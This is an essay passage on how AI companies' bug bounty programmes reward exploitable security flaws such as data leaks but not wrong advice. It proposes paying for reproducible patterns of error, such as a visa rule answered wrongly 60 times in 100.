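Many of the companies' rewards and highest ratings are for flaws that hurt users, so they count harm to others as well as to themselves. They mostly separate faults that an attacker can exploit and an engineer can repair from bad answers that would require changing the model. Of the travel site's five risks, the stolen credentials and leaked records would easily qualify for a bounty. The wrong advice and false claims would usually be handled elsewhere, although misinformation ranked near the top of OWASP's incident record.

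A researcher who can earn $15,000 for reporting a data leak and nothing for reporting a wrong visa rule will look for data leaks. The company will then have good evidence about leaks, but its estimate of H for wrong advice will remain a guess. Paying for individual mistakes would be unmanageable, but a company could pay for proof of a pattern, much as OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to work at least half the time. For example, it could reward someone who asked about the same visa rule 100 times, got the wrong answer 60 times, and showed which travellers would be turned away.
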